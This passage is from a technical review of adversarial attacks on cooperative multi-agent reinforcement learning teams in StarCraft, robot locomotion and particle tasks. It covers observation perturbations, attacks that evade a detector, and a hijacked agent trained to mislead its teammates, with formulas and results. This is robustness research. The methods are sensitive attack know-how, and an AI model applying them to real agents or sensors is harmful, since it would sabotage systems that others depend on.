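$\alpha$ is how much raising both features changes the target action's value, and $\beta$ is how much it changes the combined value of all the other actions. A useful pair has a positive $\alpha$ and a negative $\beta$, and its score is $-\alpha\beta$. The attacker picks the pair with the highest score, raises both features by a fixed step, and repeats this with further pairs until the target action has the highest value. If the attacker lowers features instead, a useful pair has a negative $\alpha$ and a positive $\beta$.

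Few single features raise the target and lower everything else, but pairs give the attacker more options because one feature can offset the other's side effects. The 96 features form 4,560 pairs, which a computer can score almost instantly once it has the derivatives.

The step size is harder to choose. If it is too small, the attacker may run out of features it can usefully change before the target action ranks first. A large step sometimes changes the features more than necessary. Lin and colleagues start with a small step and increase it until the Stalker chooses the target action or the step reaches a maximum.

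In an invented example, a Stalker observes four features and has three actions. It values attacking at 1.20, stopping at 0.90 and moving west, away from the fight, at 0.60. The attacker's policy has selected moving west as the target action. The table shows how much each action's value would change if a feature rose by 1, treating the network as linear.

| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
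|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Stop | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Move west (target) | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

For features 1 and 3, $\alpha$ is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and $\beta$ is (−0.5 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.9, so the score is 0.63. The next-best pair, features 1 and 2, scores 0.60, so the attacker raises features 1 and 3. The next table shows the three values after steps of 0.3 and 0.6. For comparison, it also shows them after a gradient-sign attack, which moves all four features by 0.2 to make the agent's attack action look worse.

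| Action | No attack | Features 1 and 3, step 0.3 | Features 1 and 3, step 0.6 | Gradient sign, 0.2 on every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | **1.20** | **1.08** | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Stop | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | **1.04** |
| Move west (target) | 0.60 | 0.81 | **1.02** | 0.64 |

A step of 0.3 narrows the gap, but the Stalker still attacks. At 0.6 it moves west. The gradient-sign attack also changes the Stalker's action, with a smaller total perturbation (0.8 instead of 1.2), but it only makes the Stalker stop. The team loses nothing if the Stalker stops between two shots, but a Stalker that moves west at every step soon leaves the fight.

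Guo, Liu and colleagues later split the attack in the same way. A network called the "director" learns which actions would hurt the team, and a gradient method called the "actor" alters the observations so that the agents take those actions. The researchers use the method against every agent at once, aiming to train more robust teams.

### What the attack did to the team

Lin and colleagues report that under attack, the team's average reward fell from 20 to about 9.4 and it won none of its games. Without the attack, the team's win rate was 98.9% according to the paper's abstract and 99.80% according to its table of results. This discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

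The team averaged a reward of 9.4 out of 20 while losing every game, because most of SMAC's reward comes from damage and kills. In StarCraft II, a Stalker has 80 points of health and 80 of shield, and a Zealot has 100 and 50, so the five enemies (two Stalkers and three Zealots) can absorb 770 points of damage. Bonuses for kills and victory bring a perfect game to about 1,020 points before scaling. The win is worth 200 of those points, or 3.9 of the 20 after scaling. A team that averages 9.4 without winning has therefore collected about 480 of the 820 points available for damage and kills. These figures are approximate because shields recover during a battle.

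The loss of 10.62 points was almost the same as the 10.65 lost under direct control. Direct control shows how much damage this policy can do when the Stalker carries out every action it selects, so the second step of the attack reduced the damage very little. The difference of 0.03 equals one extra kill bonus every six or seven games, which could be due to chance.

When an iterative version of the gradient sign method, which takes several small steps instead of one, replaced the saliency method, the team still won only 7.33% of its games. The difference from the saliency method's 0% is probably real, since a team with a true win rate of 7.33% would lose 100 games in a row only about once in 2,000 attempts.

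Results with a fixed step complicate the argument for training an adversarial policy. At the smallest fixed step that Lin and colleagues tried, the team still won 81 to 83% of its games when attacks aimed at the trained policy's target actions, but only 2% when the attack simply aimed at the Stalker's lowest-valued action.

A carefully chosen target helps only if the agent actually takes that action, which must be part of the explanation. When the change is too small for that, the Stalker takes some other action, which the adversarial policy didn't select. It is less clear why the lowest-value target works so well in the same situation. That action is normally the hardest to make the Stalker rank highest, so the saliency method may alter features for longer, until the input is so distorted that the Stalker plays badly whatever it chooses. The win rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

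The lowest-value target also works with larger steps. At a fixed step of 0.9, it left the team with no wins and needed a smaller average change to the observation than the growing-step attack did. The attacker can read the lowest-value action from the Stalker's network, without practice games or knowledge of the team's reward. An attacker who has that network can therefore reduce this team's win rate to zero without the first step of the attack. The trained policy could still add something by lowering the reward further, since reward can fall after the win rate has reached zero. It could also add something when the attacker controls the agent's actions directly, a setting in which Lin and colleagues also compared it with random actions and with the lowest-value action.

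### How large the change was

The changes in this experiment were large, unlike those in many well-known adversarial images, which look the same to a person before and after the attack. The growing-step attack had a mean $\ell_1$ norm of 8.33 over the 96 features. Each feature ranges from −1 to 1 and so can change by at most 2. A total of 8.33 is equivalent to moving four features across their whole range and a fifth part of the way. If every feature started in the middle of its range, where it can move by only 1, the attacker would have to alter at least nine.

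Spread evenly over 96 features, the same total would be only 0.087 each, or about 4% of the range. The saliency method instead concentrates its changes on the most influential pairs, and a growing step makes each of those changes larger. The total is about 1.7 times the 4.8 that a limit of 0.05 on every feature would allow. The fixed-step attack on the lowest-value action had a mean norm of 6.34, which still exceeds 4.8 by about a third.

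The perturbation is therefore "minor" only in the number of features it changes. Moving one feature across its whole range can make an enemy at the western edge of the Stalker's sight appear at the eastern edge. A few such changes can give the Stalker a thoroughly wrong picture of the battle, so its mistakes are less surprising than they would be if an imperceptible change had caused them.

Some of the altered observations would also be impossible in a real battle. SMAC gives the agent both the distance to each unit and its relative position, which must agree. A Stalker sees nine units far, so an enemy six units due east has a distance of 0.67 and a relative position of 0.67 east and 0 north. If the attacker changes the eastward position to −0.33 and leaves the distance at 0.67, a line of code could detect the contradiction. The saliency method does not keep the features consistent with one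 another. An attack that may use the whole range from −1 to 1 can also make health negative, which should never happen once health is divided by its maximum. A consistency check might reduce the damage by leaving the attacker fewer options, but it would not make the team safe, because an attacker who knew of it could restrict itself to plausible observations.

If the 16 inputs beyond the game's own 80 are the agent's last action and its identity, they come from the agent's own software, not from a sensor. An attacker who can rewrite them can make the shared network treat one Stalker as another member of the team, such as a Zealot. But rewriting them would require access to the agent's internal computation, which is much more than the ability to tamper with its observations.

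### How far the result carries

Each perturbation setting ran for 100 games. Losing all 100 is stronger evidence than losing all 32 games of a standard SMAC evaluation, but the true win rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 2% and 0% results above may therefore reflect the same true win rate, as may the 81% and 83% results. Some reported percentages must also pool more than one batch, because 100 games can only give whole percentages, and a figure of 7.33% requires at least 150 games.

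Playing more games with the same trained team would reduce the effect of luck in individual battles, but it would not show whether a QMIX team trained from a different random start is equally fragile. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the weakness is not limited to one team. He, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up with QMIX, 2s3z and a single Stalker as the target, and averaged their results over ten random seeds. Their attack uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to choose each perturbation based on the earlier ones. It lowered the team's reward and win rate, and it reduced reward more than a gradient-sign attack designed for cooperative teams. Which attack did better matters less than the fact that a second group found the same weakness, because the two attacks limit the size of the change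 differently.

Both experiments use only the 2s3z map, where the Stalker is one of five agents and one of only two that can shoot from a distance. The results may not hold for a Zealot, let alone for one Marine among 27. Other perturbation attacks suggest that the map matters a great deal. In the 2025 paper *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, several attacks reduced a team's win rate to zero on 1c3s5z, while the most damaging attack on 27m_vs_30m reduced it from 94% to 23%. Those attacks took place under different conditions from Lin and colleagues', so they provide little evidence of what altering one Stalker's observations can do, but they do show that a team can lose every game on one map and still win some on another.

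Liu, McCalmon and colleagues criticise the experiment on similar grounds in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The experiment tested only one algorithm in one environment, and the attacker had full access to the compromised agent's network and knew the team's reward function. Like Li and colleagues in the minority-influence paper, they doubt that an attacker could usually alter an agent's input directly. For example, a trader can place orders that appear in a competitor's data feed but cannot change other traders' orders.

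Only the trained policy requires knowledge of the reward, so that objection doesn't apply to the lowest-value target. Both require access to the network, but later attacks have weakened this objection. Andam and colleagues came close to white-box results in two StarCraft tasks with an attacker who had only the agents' observations. It is harder to show in simulation that an attacker could alter an agent's inputs at all, but faulty sensors can corrupt them without an attacker. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies which withstand noise in every agent's actions may still fail when noise affects just one agent's observations.

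## Observation attacks with less knowledge and in other tasks

Lin and colleagues could read the Stalker's network and tested their attack on a single StarCraft map. Four later studies change these conditions. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) still uses the agents' networks but attacks simulated robots. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* replaces the networks with copies learned from the team's behaviour. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), a later version of their paper discussed above, uses only the agents' observations, or no information about the agents' behaviour. *Adversarial attacks on cooperative multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (Zan, Zhu and Hu, 2023) computes a perturbation for one agent and reuses it on others.

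The two attacks by Andam and colleagues perturb every agent by default, so their main results do not show what one compromised agent can do. The other studies differ in how many agents they perturb.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Agents perturbed | Tasks | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-MBA, Pham and colleagues | Policy gradients and recorded play | One in most robot tests; two or all three in the particle task | Multi-agent MuJoCo, particle task | A limit per feature (0.05 in the main comparison) or on the total change |
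| AdapAM | Observations, actions and the full state, plus rewards in practice; no parameters | One at each step, not always the same one | StarCraft, football, particle tasks | Smallest change that works; the most altered feature moves by 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Align, Andam and colleagues | Observations | **All by default** | Foraging, warehouse, StarCraft | 0.03 to 0.2 per feature; 0.1 to 0.75 in foraging |
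| Hadamard, Andam and colleagues | Number of agents and length of an observation | **All by default** | The same | The same |
| Group attack, Zan and colleagues | Parameters of every agent | One group of similar agents | Particle tasks, StarCraft | A limit per feature |

### Steering a robot towards a failure state

Pham and colleagues attack three kinds of robot from multi-agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks that *FACMAC* (2020) introduced. Ant has four legs and Walker has two, and one agent controls each leg. HalfCheetah has a front and a rear leg, with one agent per leg in one version and one for each of its six joints in the other. The teams trained with MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each agent a policy with continuous actions and uses a critic with access to all the agents' information.

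Their attack, c-MBA, needs no adversarial policy. The attacker picks a failure state, learns a model of the robot's physics and looks for the perturbation that brings the next state closest to failure. For one compromised agent $i$, it solves

$$\min_{\Delta^i}\ d\big(\hat s_{t+1},\,s_{\text{fail}}\big),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\mathbf u_t),\qquad u^i_t=\pi^i(o^i_t+\Delta^i),\qquad \lVert\Delta^i\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

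while every other agent acts on its true observation. Here $s_t$ joins the observations of all the agents, $f$ is the learned model, and $d$ measures distance. The perturbation enters only through the policy, because false sensor readings change what the agent does but do not move the robot by themselves. The altered observation must also stay within its valid range.

The attacker starts from a random perturbation and improves it in small steps along the gradient

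$$\nabla_{\Delta^i}\,d=\Big(\frac{\partial \pi^i}{\partial o^i}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u^i}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat s}\,d .$$

From right to left, the factors give the attacker the direction the robot should move, the change in joint command that would move it that way, and the change in input that would produce that command. The gradient is useful here because a joint's command, unlike a StarCraft unit's choice of action, shifts a little whenever the input does.

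Looking one step ahead works well only if the failure state itself means lasting harm. Pham and colleagues choose a body height of zero for Walker, since an episode ends when the robot falls, and zero velocity for HalfCheetah and Ant. They also try a rule that needs no knowledge of the robot, in which the attacker finds the transition with the lowest reward in its recorded data and targets the state that followed. In the tests on single agents, this rule did as well as the hand-picked targets or better. It might work less well in a task where a low reward does not lead to low rewards later.

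In Ant, with one agent's observations perturbed by at most 0.05 per feature, c-MBA reduced the team's reward by 66% more than an adapted version of the two-step attack by Lin and colleagues, 503% more than Gaussian noise and 806% more than uniform noise. For every 100 points of reward lost to c-MBA, the team lost about 60 to the two-step attack, 17 to Gaussian noise and 11 to uniform noise. The paper's claim that c-MBA reduces team reward by a factor of up to eight or nine seems to refer to the comparison with uniform noise. It compares the damage from two attacks and does not mean that the team kept only a ninth of its reward.

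In one example illustrated in the paper, an attack on a single leg made the Ant robot flip over after 440 steps, while the other attacks on the same leg failed to stop it. This outcome depends on the agents sharing a body.

c-MBA's advantage over noise was much smaller under a limit on the total change. On the six-agent HalfCheetah, with an $\ell_1$ budget of 1.0, c-MBA did at most 42% more damage than uniform noise. With two agents in Ant perturbed by up to 0.025 per feature, c-MBA did 68% more damage than the two-step attack and 713% more than uniform noise, which is close to the ratios for one agent perturbed by up to 0.05.

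The attack doesn't need an accurate physics model. Pham and colleagues collected a million transitions for each robot and compared three models on Ant. The best had a mean squared prediction error of 0.33. The worst, trained with a single pass through 200,000 transitions, had an error of 0.79, compared with 1.24 for an untrained network. The attack did about the same damage with either model, probably because the attacker only needs to know roughly which way a change of command will push the robot.

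Pham and colleagues argue that c-MBA is more practical than training an adversarial policy, which may require control of all the agents to collect bad trajectories. But their own data come partly from a random policy, and collecting those data also requires someone to control the joints. They also say that an attacker with a fixed set of victims can run the attack on each agent independently, although their optimisation feeds the states and actions of the whole team into $f$. c-MBA still needs the gradient of the compromised agent's policy, but it avoids calculating which action hurts the team most in the long run.

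### Copying the team from its behaviour

AdapAM, the attack in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, does not need the policy's parameters. The attacker records what the agents observe and do, then trains a proxy for each agent by adversarial imitation. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the real agent's observation-action pairs from the proxy's, and the proxy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the real ones. Once the proxy behaves like the agent, the attacker can compute gradients through the proxy instead of the agent's policy.

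At every time step, a separate selection policy picks a victim and then a harmful action for that agent. On 27m_vs_30m, where each of 27 Marines has 36 actions, picking both at once would mean choosing among 972 options instead of 27 and then 36. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the team's reward reversed.

To induce the chosen action $\hat u$, the attacker looks for the altered observation $\tilde o$ that minimises

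$$\lVert \tilde o-o\rVert_2+\max\Big(\max_{u\neq\hat u}Z(u\mid\tilde o)-Z(\hat u\mid\tilde o),\;0\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the proxy's score for an action before the scores become probabilities. The second term is positive as long as another action scores higher and falls to zero when $\hat u$ comes out on top. From then on only the first term matters, and it keeps the change small. The paper credits this method, by Carlini and Wagner, with a 100% success rate. That can hold only for the network whose gradients the attacker uses. How often the real agent follows depends on how well its proxy imitates it.

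The attack is black-box because it doesn't need the agents' parameters, but it still requires considerable information and access. The selection policy takes the full state as input and learns from the team's rewards in practice games. The paper also assumes that the attacker can control the victim's actions during practice. At deployment, the attacker alters only observations, but it needs access to every agent's sensors because the victim may change at every step.

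The table gives the win rates of QMIX teams attacked at every time step. The columns for one fixed agent come from the paper's own runs of Lin and colleagues' attack and Li and colleagues' minority-influence takeover.

| Task | No attack | AdapAM, one agent per step | Noise on all agents | Altered observations, one fixed agent | Takeover, one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 17% |
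| 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% | 25% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% | 36% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% | 39% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 16% |

Altering one fixed agent's observations lowered the win rate by 47 to 94 percentage points, but no team lost every game. The attack that had reduced a five-agent team to no wins on 2s3z left an eight-agent team winning 32% of its games. AdapAM attacks for the same number of agent-steps as an attack on one fixed agent but harms the team more. This may be partly because an attack on a fixed StarCraft unit ends when that unit dies, while AdapAM can switch to a living one.

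AdapAM also did more damage than the takeover of one fixed agent. This is consistent with the earlier ordering of the two channels, which holds only for attacks on the same agent at the same steps. When both attacks targeted a fixed agent, the takeover did more damage in all six tasks, but the differences in the football tasks were only one and five points, and the table includes no measure of uncertainty.

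The comparison with noise is uneven because the noise hits all the agents, and its largest change to a feature is 0.31 to 0.40, against 0.10 to 0.19 for AdapAM. The noise does about as well as AdapAM on most maps and slightly better on the two largest, so an attacker who can reach every sensor and does not mind being noticed could defeat these teams without proxies or a selection policy. The paper names this baseline after Guo and colleagues' testing method, though their own test of observations used gradients. The paper does not test noise of AdapAM's size on a single agent, which would have shown how much the careful choice of perturbation adds.

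To measure stealth, the paper uses a detector that predicts what each agent should do and flags unlikely actions. The detector's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it catches, and 1 is perfect detection. The detector scored 0.36 to 0.71 against AdapAM and 0.82 to 0.92 against noise on all agents. Part of that gap may come from how the score is calculated. If it counts each agent separately, a detector that flags every agent scores 1 when all 27 Marines are under attack, but only 0.07 when one is. The attack on one fixed agent's observations is a better comparison. The detector scored 0.61 to 0.79 against that attack, which is 0.07 to 0.26 higher than against AdapAM on the same task.

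AdapAM was easier to detect on the tasks where it did more damage. Its detection scores were lowest on bane_vs_bane (0.39) and 27m_vs_30m (0.36), where the teams still won more than a fifth of their games. On the four tasks where the teams won no games, the scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.67. An attacker who alters one member of a large team is hard to detect but also has less influence on the battle.

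Adversarial training gave little protection against AdapAM. ROMANCE exposes a team to varied attackers during training, but AdapAM still reduced the win rate of ROMANCE-trained teams from 91% to 0% on 1c3s5z and from 94% to 0% on 8m.

Earlier work also let the victims change during an episode. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) search for critical agents and their worst actions at each step, using the victims' policies to compute the perturbations. *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* extends changing victims to continuous actions.

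### Making the agents disagree about what they see

Andam and colleagues base their attack on the idea that agents need consistent information to cooperate, and they do not try to induce any particular action. Marines who concentrate their fire, for example, must agree on which enemy is weakest, and a small change to the health values they see can make them pick different targets.

In the Align attack, the attacker records the agents' observations and trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. It then perturbs the observations so that the prediction fails as badly as possible:

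$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert f(\mathbf o^{-i}+\delta^{-i})-(o^i+\delta^i)\big\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta^i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The attacker trained $f$, so it can compute gradients without access to the team's policies. The perturbations change both the network's prediction and the observation being predicted.

A made-up case with two agents shows why an attacker benefits from perturbing both. Each agent sees the same object at position 0.50, and the attacker can move each reading by up to 0.10. If it moves both to 0.60, the agents are wrong but still agree. If it moves one to 0.60 and the other to 0.40, their readings differ by 0.20. An attacker with access to only one agent can create a difference of at most 0.10.

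The attack needs little data. Andam and colleagues normally recorded 5,000 steps, but they found no noticeable difference between 1,000 and 100,000. They say earlier attacks required millions of samples, citing Pham and colleagues. That study used a million transitions, but 200,000 worked about as well on Ant, so its attack needs roughly 200 to 1,000 times as much data. Unlike c-MBA, Align also does not need to record actions.

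For an attacker who cannot even read the observations, the paper proposes the Hadamard attack. It moves each feature up or down by $\epsilon$, in a pattern that differs between agents. For three agents and eight features, the perturbations are

$$\epsilon\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+&+&+&+&+&+\\+&-&+&-&+&-&+&-\\+&+&-&-&+&+&-&-\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any two rows agree in four places and differ in four, so they are orthogonal. The attacker therefore pushes the agents in unrelated directions, using the full budget on every feature it alters. The number of altered features must be a power of two, so some features stay unchanged. On 10m_vs_11m, the attack alters 64 of 105 features.

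Orthogonality may not explain the attack's success. Two random patterns of plus and minus signs over 64 features are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.125. A Hadamard pattern also moves every feature it covers by the full $\epsilon$, while uniform noise moves a feature by half that on average. The comparison includes four kinds of noise (uniform, normal, exponential and slowly drifting) but not random shifts of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which would have separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of its size.

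Andam and colleagues tested both attacks in 22 tasks, with 50 episodes per setting. Ten tasks come from Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid; six from a warehouse, in which robots fetch shelves; and six from StarCraft. In foraging, returns fell fastest where the agents had to collect each item together. The Hadamard attack matched or beat Align in foraging tasks where agents had a limited view and had to cooperate closely, and in the warehouse when the robots saw only a 3 × 3 area. Align worked consistently across the StarCraft tasks, but the Hadamard attack had no clear advantage over the most damaging noise on 10m_vs_11m, 27m_vs_30m and a five-against-five Protoss battle.

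Attacks that do not stop a team may still slow it down. In one fully observable foraging task, Align made episodes 6% longer at a budget of 0.1 and 286% longer at 0.75. The larger slowdown required a large change to each reading, and at the smallest budgets some episodes became shorter.

Andam and colleagues found that Align generally remained effective when they perturbed fewer agents, as long as these made up at least half the team. They also tested attacks on single agents, but the results do not show that one is usually enough. The Hadamard attack weakened faster than Align as the number of perturbed agents fell. This would be expected, because the attack makes perturbations orthogonal to one another, and with only one compromised agent there is no second perturbation.

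Using the prediction network to choose which agents receive the Hadamard pattern, rather than choosing them at random, lowered returns by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and about 6 in the other two benchmarks. The largest additional drop was 58 points, in a cooperative foraging task with two of three agents perturbed. With one agent perturbed in the same task, the choice changed returns by less than 4 points.

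### Reusing one agent's perturbation on others

The attack by Zan and colleagues transfers perturbations between teammates instead of from a surrogate to its target. The attacker uses k-means clustering to divide the team into groups of agents with similar features, which in StarCraft include position, health and distance from the enemy. It picks the group that contributes most to the team's reward, computes a gradient-sign perturbation for one member and adds it to the observations of the whole group. It regroups the agents every few steps because they move and their contributions change.

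For a QMIX team, the attacker measures an agent's contribution by comparing the team's value for the action it took with the average value over the actions it might have taken, while its teammates' actions stay fixed:

$$c^i=Q_{tot}(\mathbf u)-\sum_{u'}\pi^i(u'\mid\tau^i)\,Q_{tot}(\mathbf u^{-i},u').$$

A first-order calculation shows when the reuse should work. Let $g_i$ be the gradient, with respect to agent $i$'s observation, of a loss that grows as its preferred action becomes less likely. The perturbation for agent $i$ is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. If the attacker adds it to the observation of agent $j$, that agent's loss changes by about

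$$\epsilon\sum_k g_{jk}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{ik}),$$

where $k$ runs over the features. A perturbation computed for agent $j$ itself would raise the loss by $\epsilon\sum_k|g_{jk}|$. If all the gradients have the same size and the two agents' signs agree on a share $p$ of the features, the borrowed perturbation achieves $2p-1$ of that effect. At 75% agreement it is half as effective, and at 50% it has no effect on average. Grouping helps because two Marines who stand close together and have similar health are likely to respond to the same features in the same direction.

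Zan and colleagues report that the attack considerably lowers rewards and win rates with less computation, in two particle tasks and on the StarCraft maps 2s3z and 5m_vs_6m. The attacker still has to alter every agent's observations, and under the threat model it knows every agent's parameters, so the experiments do not show that access to one agent is enough. Transfer would matter more to an attacker who had captured one robot and could broadcast the same interference to the rest. In StarCraft teams that share one network, the perturbation only has to transfer between observations.

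They also argue that an attacker should not keep targeting the same agent, because that agent's partners would notice and change their policy, although loyal teammates with fixed policies cannot make such a change.

### One agent in the particle tasks

The particle tasks give conflicting evidence about a single compromised agent. When Pham and colleagues attacked a team of three, c-MBA did only slightly better than random noise with two agents perturbed, and much better only with all three perturbed. The two-step attack did poorly because the adversarial policy trained in its first step could not lower the team's reward effectively, even with direct control of one agent. Since a takeover can do at least as much harm as an observation attack on the same agent, this suggests that altering one agent's observations would also have done little in that task. This inference is uncertain because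 training may have missed a more harmful policy.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* found much larger effects in *Spread* and in *Reference*, a particle task in which the agents must also communicate.

| Condition | *Spread*, total reward | *Reference*, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | −546.99 | −9.72 |
| Altered observations, one fixed agent | −968.30 | −35.08 |
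| AdapAM, one agent per step | −1,059.49 | −38.80 |
| Noise on all agents | −1,056.90 | −37.71 |

Altering one fixed agent's observations lowered the team's score by 421 points in *Spread*, 82% of the loss under AdapAM, and by 25 points in *Reference*, 87% of the loss under AdapAM. Being able to change victims added less in these tasks than in StarCraft, where it reduced the team from some wins to none on two maps. Particles do not die, so a fixed victim remains useful to the attacker for the whole episode.

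Differences between the two set-ups could account for the conflict. Pham and colleagues attacked MADDPG teams with continuous actions, and the other study attacked QMIX teams, which choose from a short list of actions. The task also limits how much damage one agent can do. In *Spread*, an agent that abandons its landmark leaves it uncovered and may collide with its teammates, but they can still reach their own landmarks. The standard form of *Reference* has only two agents, each of which knows where the other should go. An agent that misreads its observations may go to the wrong place and also send its partner to the wrong landmark.

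## Handing one agent's actions to an attacker

An attacker that takes over one member of the team can only use actions that the game or robot allows. A hijacked StarCraft unit, for example, can't shoot its own side, but it can refuse to fight, block a teammate's path, walk into enemy fire or act in a way that leads the others into a mistake.

The plain method trains the attacker on the negative of the team's reward while the other policies stay fixed. Guo and colleagues used a version of it against QMIX and MAPPO teams. The attacker often learns little more than to abandon its team. When *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used the plain method as a baseline in StarCraft, the hostile Marines ran away from the battle. In the minority-influence paper by Li and colleagues, a robot trained with it drove off alone while the rest of the swarm gathered as usual.

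Desertion is easy to learn because the team loses the attacker's contribution immediately. Misleading a teammate lowers the reward only if the teammate reacts with a bad choice that later hurts the team. An attacker learning by trial and error can take a very long time to connect that harm with its earlier move. Both papers therefore add a reward for affecting teammates, though they measure the effect differently.

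### Measuring influence

Li and colleagues call their attack adversarial minority influence, after the idea in social psychology that a minority can persuade a majority. The attacker earns a bonus when its teammates are likely to take actions that would hurt the team. Computing the bonus requires a measure of influence and a harmful action for each teammate.

A common measure of influence between agents is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one agent's action reduces the uncertainty about another's. Entropy, written $H$, measures that uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the action is certain and 1 for an even choice between two actions. For the compromised agent $i$ and a loyal teammate $j$, given the state and the loyal agents' current actions, mutual information is

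$$I(u^i_t;u^j_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf u^{-i}_t)=H(u^j_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf u^{-i}_t)-H(u^j_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf u^{-i}_t,u^i_t).$$

The first entropy term measures how uncertain an observer is about the teammate's next action without knowing what the attacker just did. The second measures the uncertainty that remains when the observer does know.

An attacker can therefore raise mutual information by choosing actions after which its teammates are easy to predict. Li and colleagues argue that this is the easiest way to raise it, because only the attacker's policy can change. The attacker ends up fitting in with the team, which produces high mutual information but does little harm. They call the subtracted entropy the majority's influence on the minority, and they drop it.

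A small invented example shows the problem. The attacker can hold its position or withdraw, and a teammate then either fires at the enemy or follows the attacker away from the fight. The teammate follows with probability 0.1 if the attacker holds and 0.8 if it withdraws. The table compares three attacker policies. Its last column gives the measure that Li and colleagues finally use, with "follow" as the harmful target action.

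| Attacker's policy | Chance that the teammate follows | Entropy, attacker's action unknown | Entropy, attacker's action known | Mutual information | Targeted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Hold or withdraw, half the time each | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −1.1 |
| Always withdraw | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.4 |

Always withdrawing does the most harm, but its mutual information is zero, as it is for any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. An observer who knows the situation learns nothing from being told the action. The dropped term also subtracts 0.47 bits when the attacker holds and 0.72 bits when it withdraws, so it favours holding, which leaves the teammate fighting as usual, over the more harmful withdrawal.

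Dropping that term does not solve everything. The remaining entropy is still higher for the mixed policy (0.99) than for always withdrawing (0.72), because it is highest when the teammate acts at random. Random play is not the worst that can happen to a team. Li and colleagues rewrite the entropy as

$$H(u^j_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf u^{-i}_t)=c-D_{KL}\big(\bar p^{\,j}_t\,\Vert\,\mathcal U\big),\qquad \bar p^{\,j}_t(u)=\sum_{v}\nu(v\mid\tau^i_t)\,p_\phi(u\mid s_t,v,\mathbf u^{-i}_t).$$

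Here $\nu$ is the attacker's policy and $p_\phi$ is a network that predicts the teammate's next action. $\bar p^{\,j}_t$ averages its predictions over everything the attacker might do. $\mathcal U$ is the uniform distribution, $c$ is a constant, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the averaged prediction is from uniform. Written like this, maximising entropy means pushing the teammate towards random play. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a chosen harmful action $\hat u^j$ and the divergence with a simpler distance. For discrete actions, they use

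$$I^j_t=-\lVert\bar p^{\,j}_t-\mathbf 1_{\hat u^j}\rVert_1=-2\big(1-\bar p^{\,j}_t(\hat u^j)\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1_{\hat u^j}$ puts all the probability on the target action. When the teammate follows with probability 0.8, the influence is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4.

The equality on the right follows from the definition of the $\ell_1$ distance and shows that the measure depends only on how likely the teammate is to take the target action. For continuous actions, Li and colleagues use the predicted probability density of the target directly. They also report that the attack is not sensitive to the choice of distance, but three of the five alternatives they compared are nearly the same measure for discrete actions, which weakens this evidence. The $\ell_1$ distance, the $\ell_\infty$ distance and the plain probability then differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

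### Choosing the target actions

Another learner, the targeted adversarial oracle, proposes the targets. At every step, it takes the full state and the agents' actions as input and outputs one harmful next action for each teammate. These targets affect the game only through the attacker's bonus. The oracle's reward is the attacker's reward without that bonus, so it has to learn which targets lead to a larger loss for the team over a whole episode.

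The oracle also adapts to what the attacker can achieve. An ambitious target can work if a teammate responds strongly to the attacker, but it achieves nothing if the teammate hardly responds. In that case, a modest change that the attacker can bring about is more useful.

The full reward for the attacker is

$$r^{\text{AMI}}_t=r^{\alpha}_t+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}I^j_t,$$

where $r^\alpha_t$ is the ordinary adversarial reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence. In the example, changing from always holding to always withdrawing raises the teammate's term from −1.8 to −0.4. With $\lambda=0.1$, this is worth 0.14 per step.

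In each round of training, the attacker plays a batch of games with the loyal team. The prediction network trains on the teammates' choices in those games, so the attacker never needs the teammates' parameters. The oracle then updates its policy using the adversarial reward, and after that the attacker updates its own using the combined reward. Both updates use PPO, the algorithm behind MAPPO. During the attack itself, the attacker uses neither the oracle nor the prediction network.

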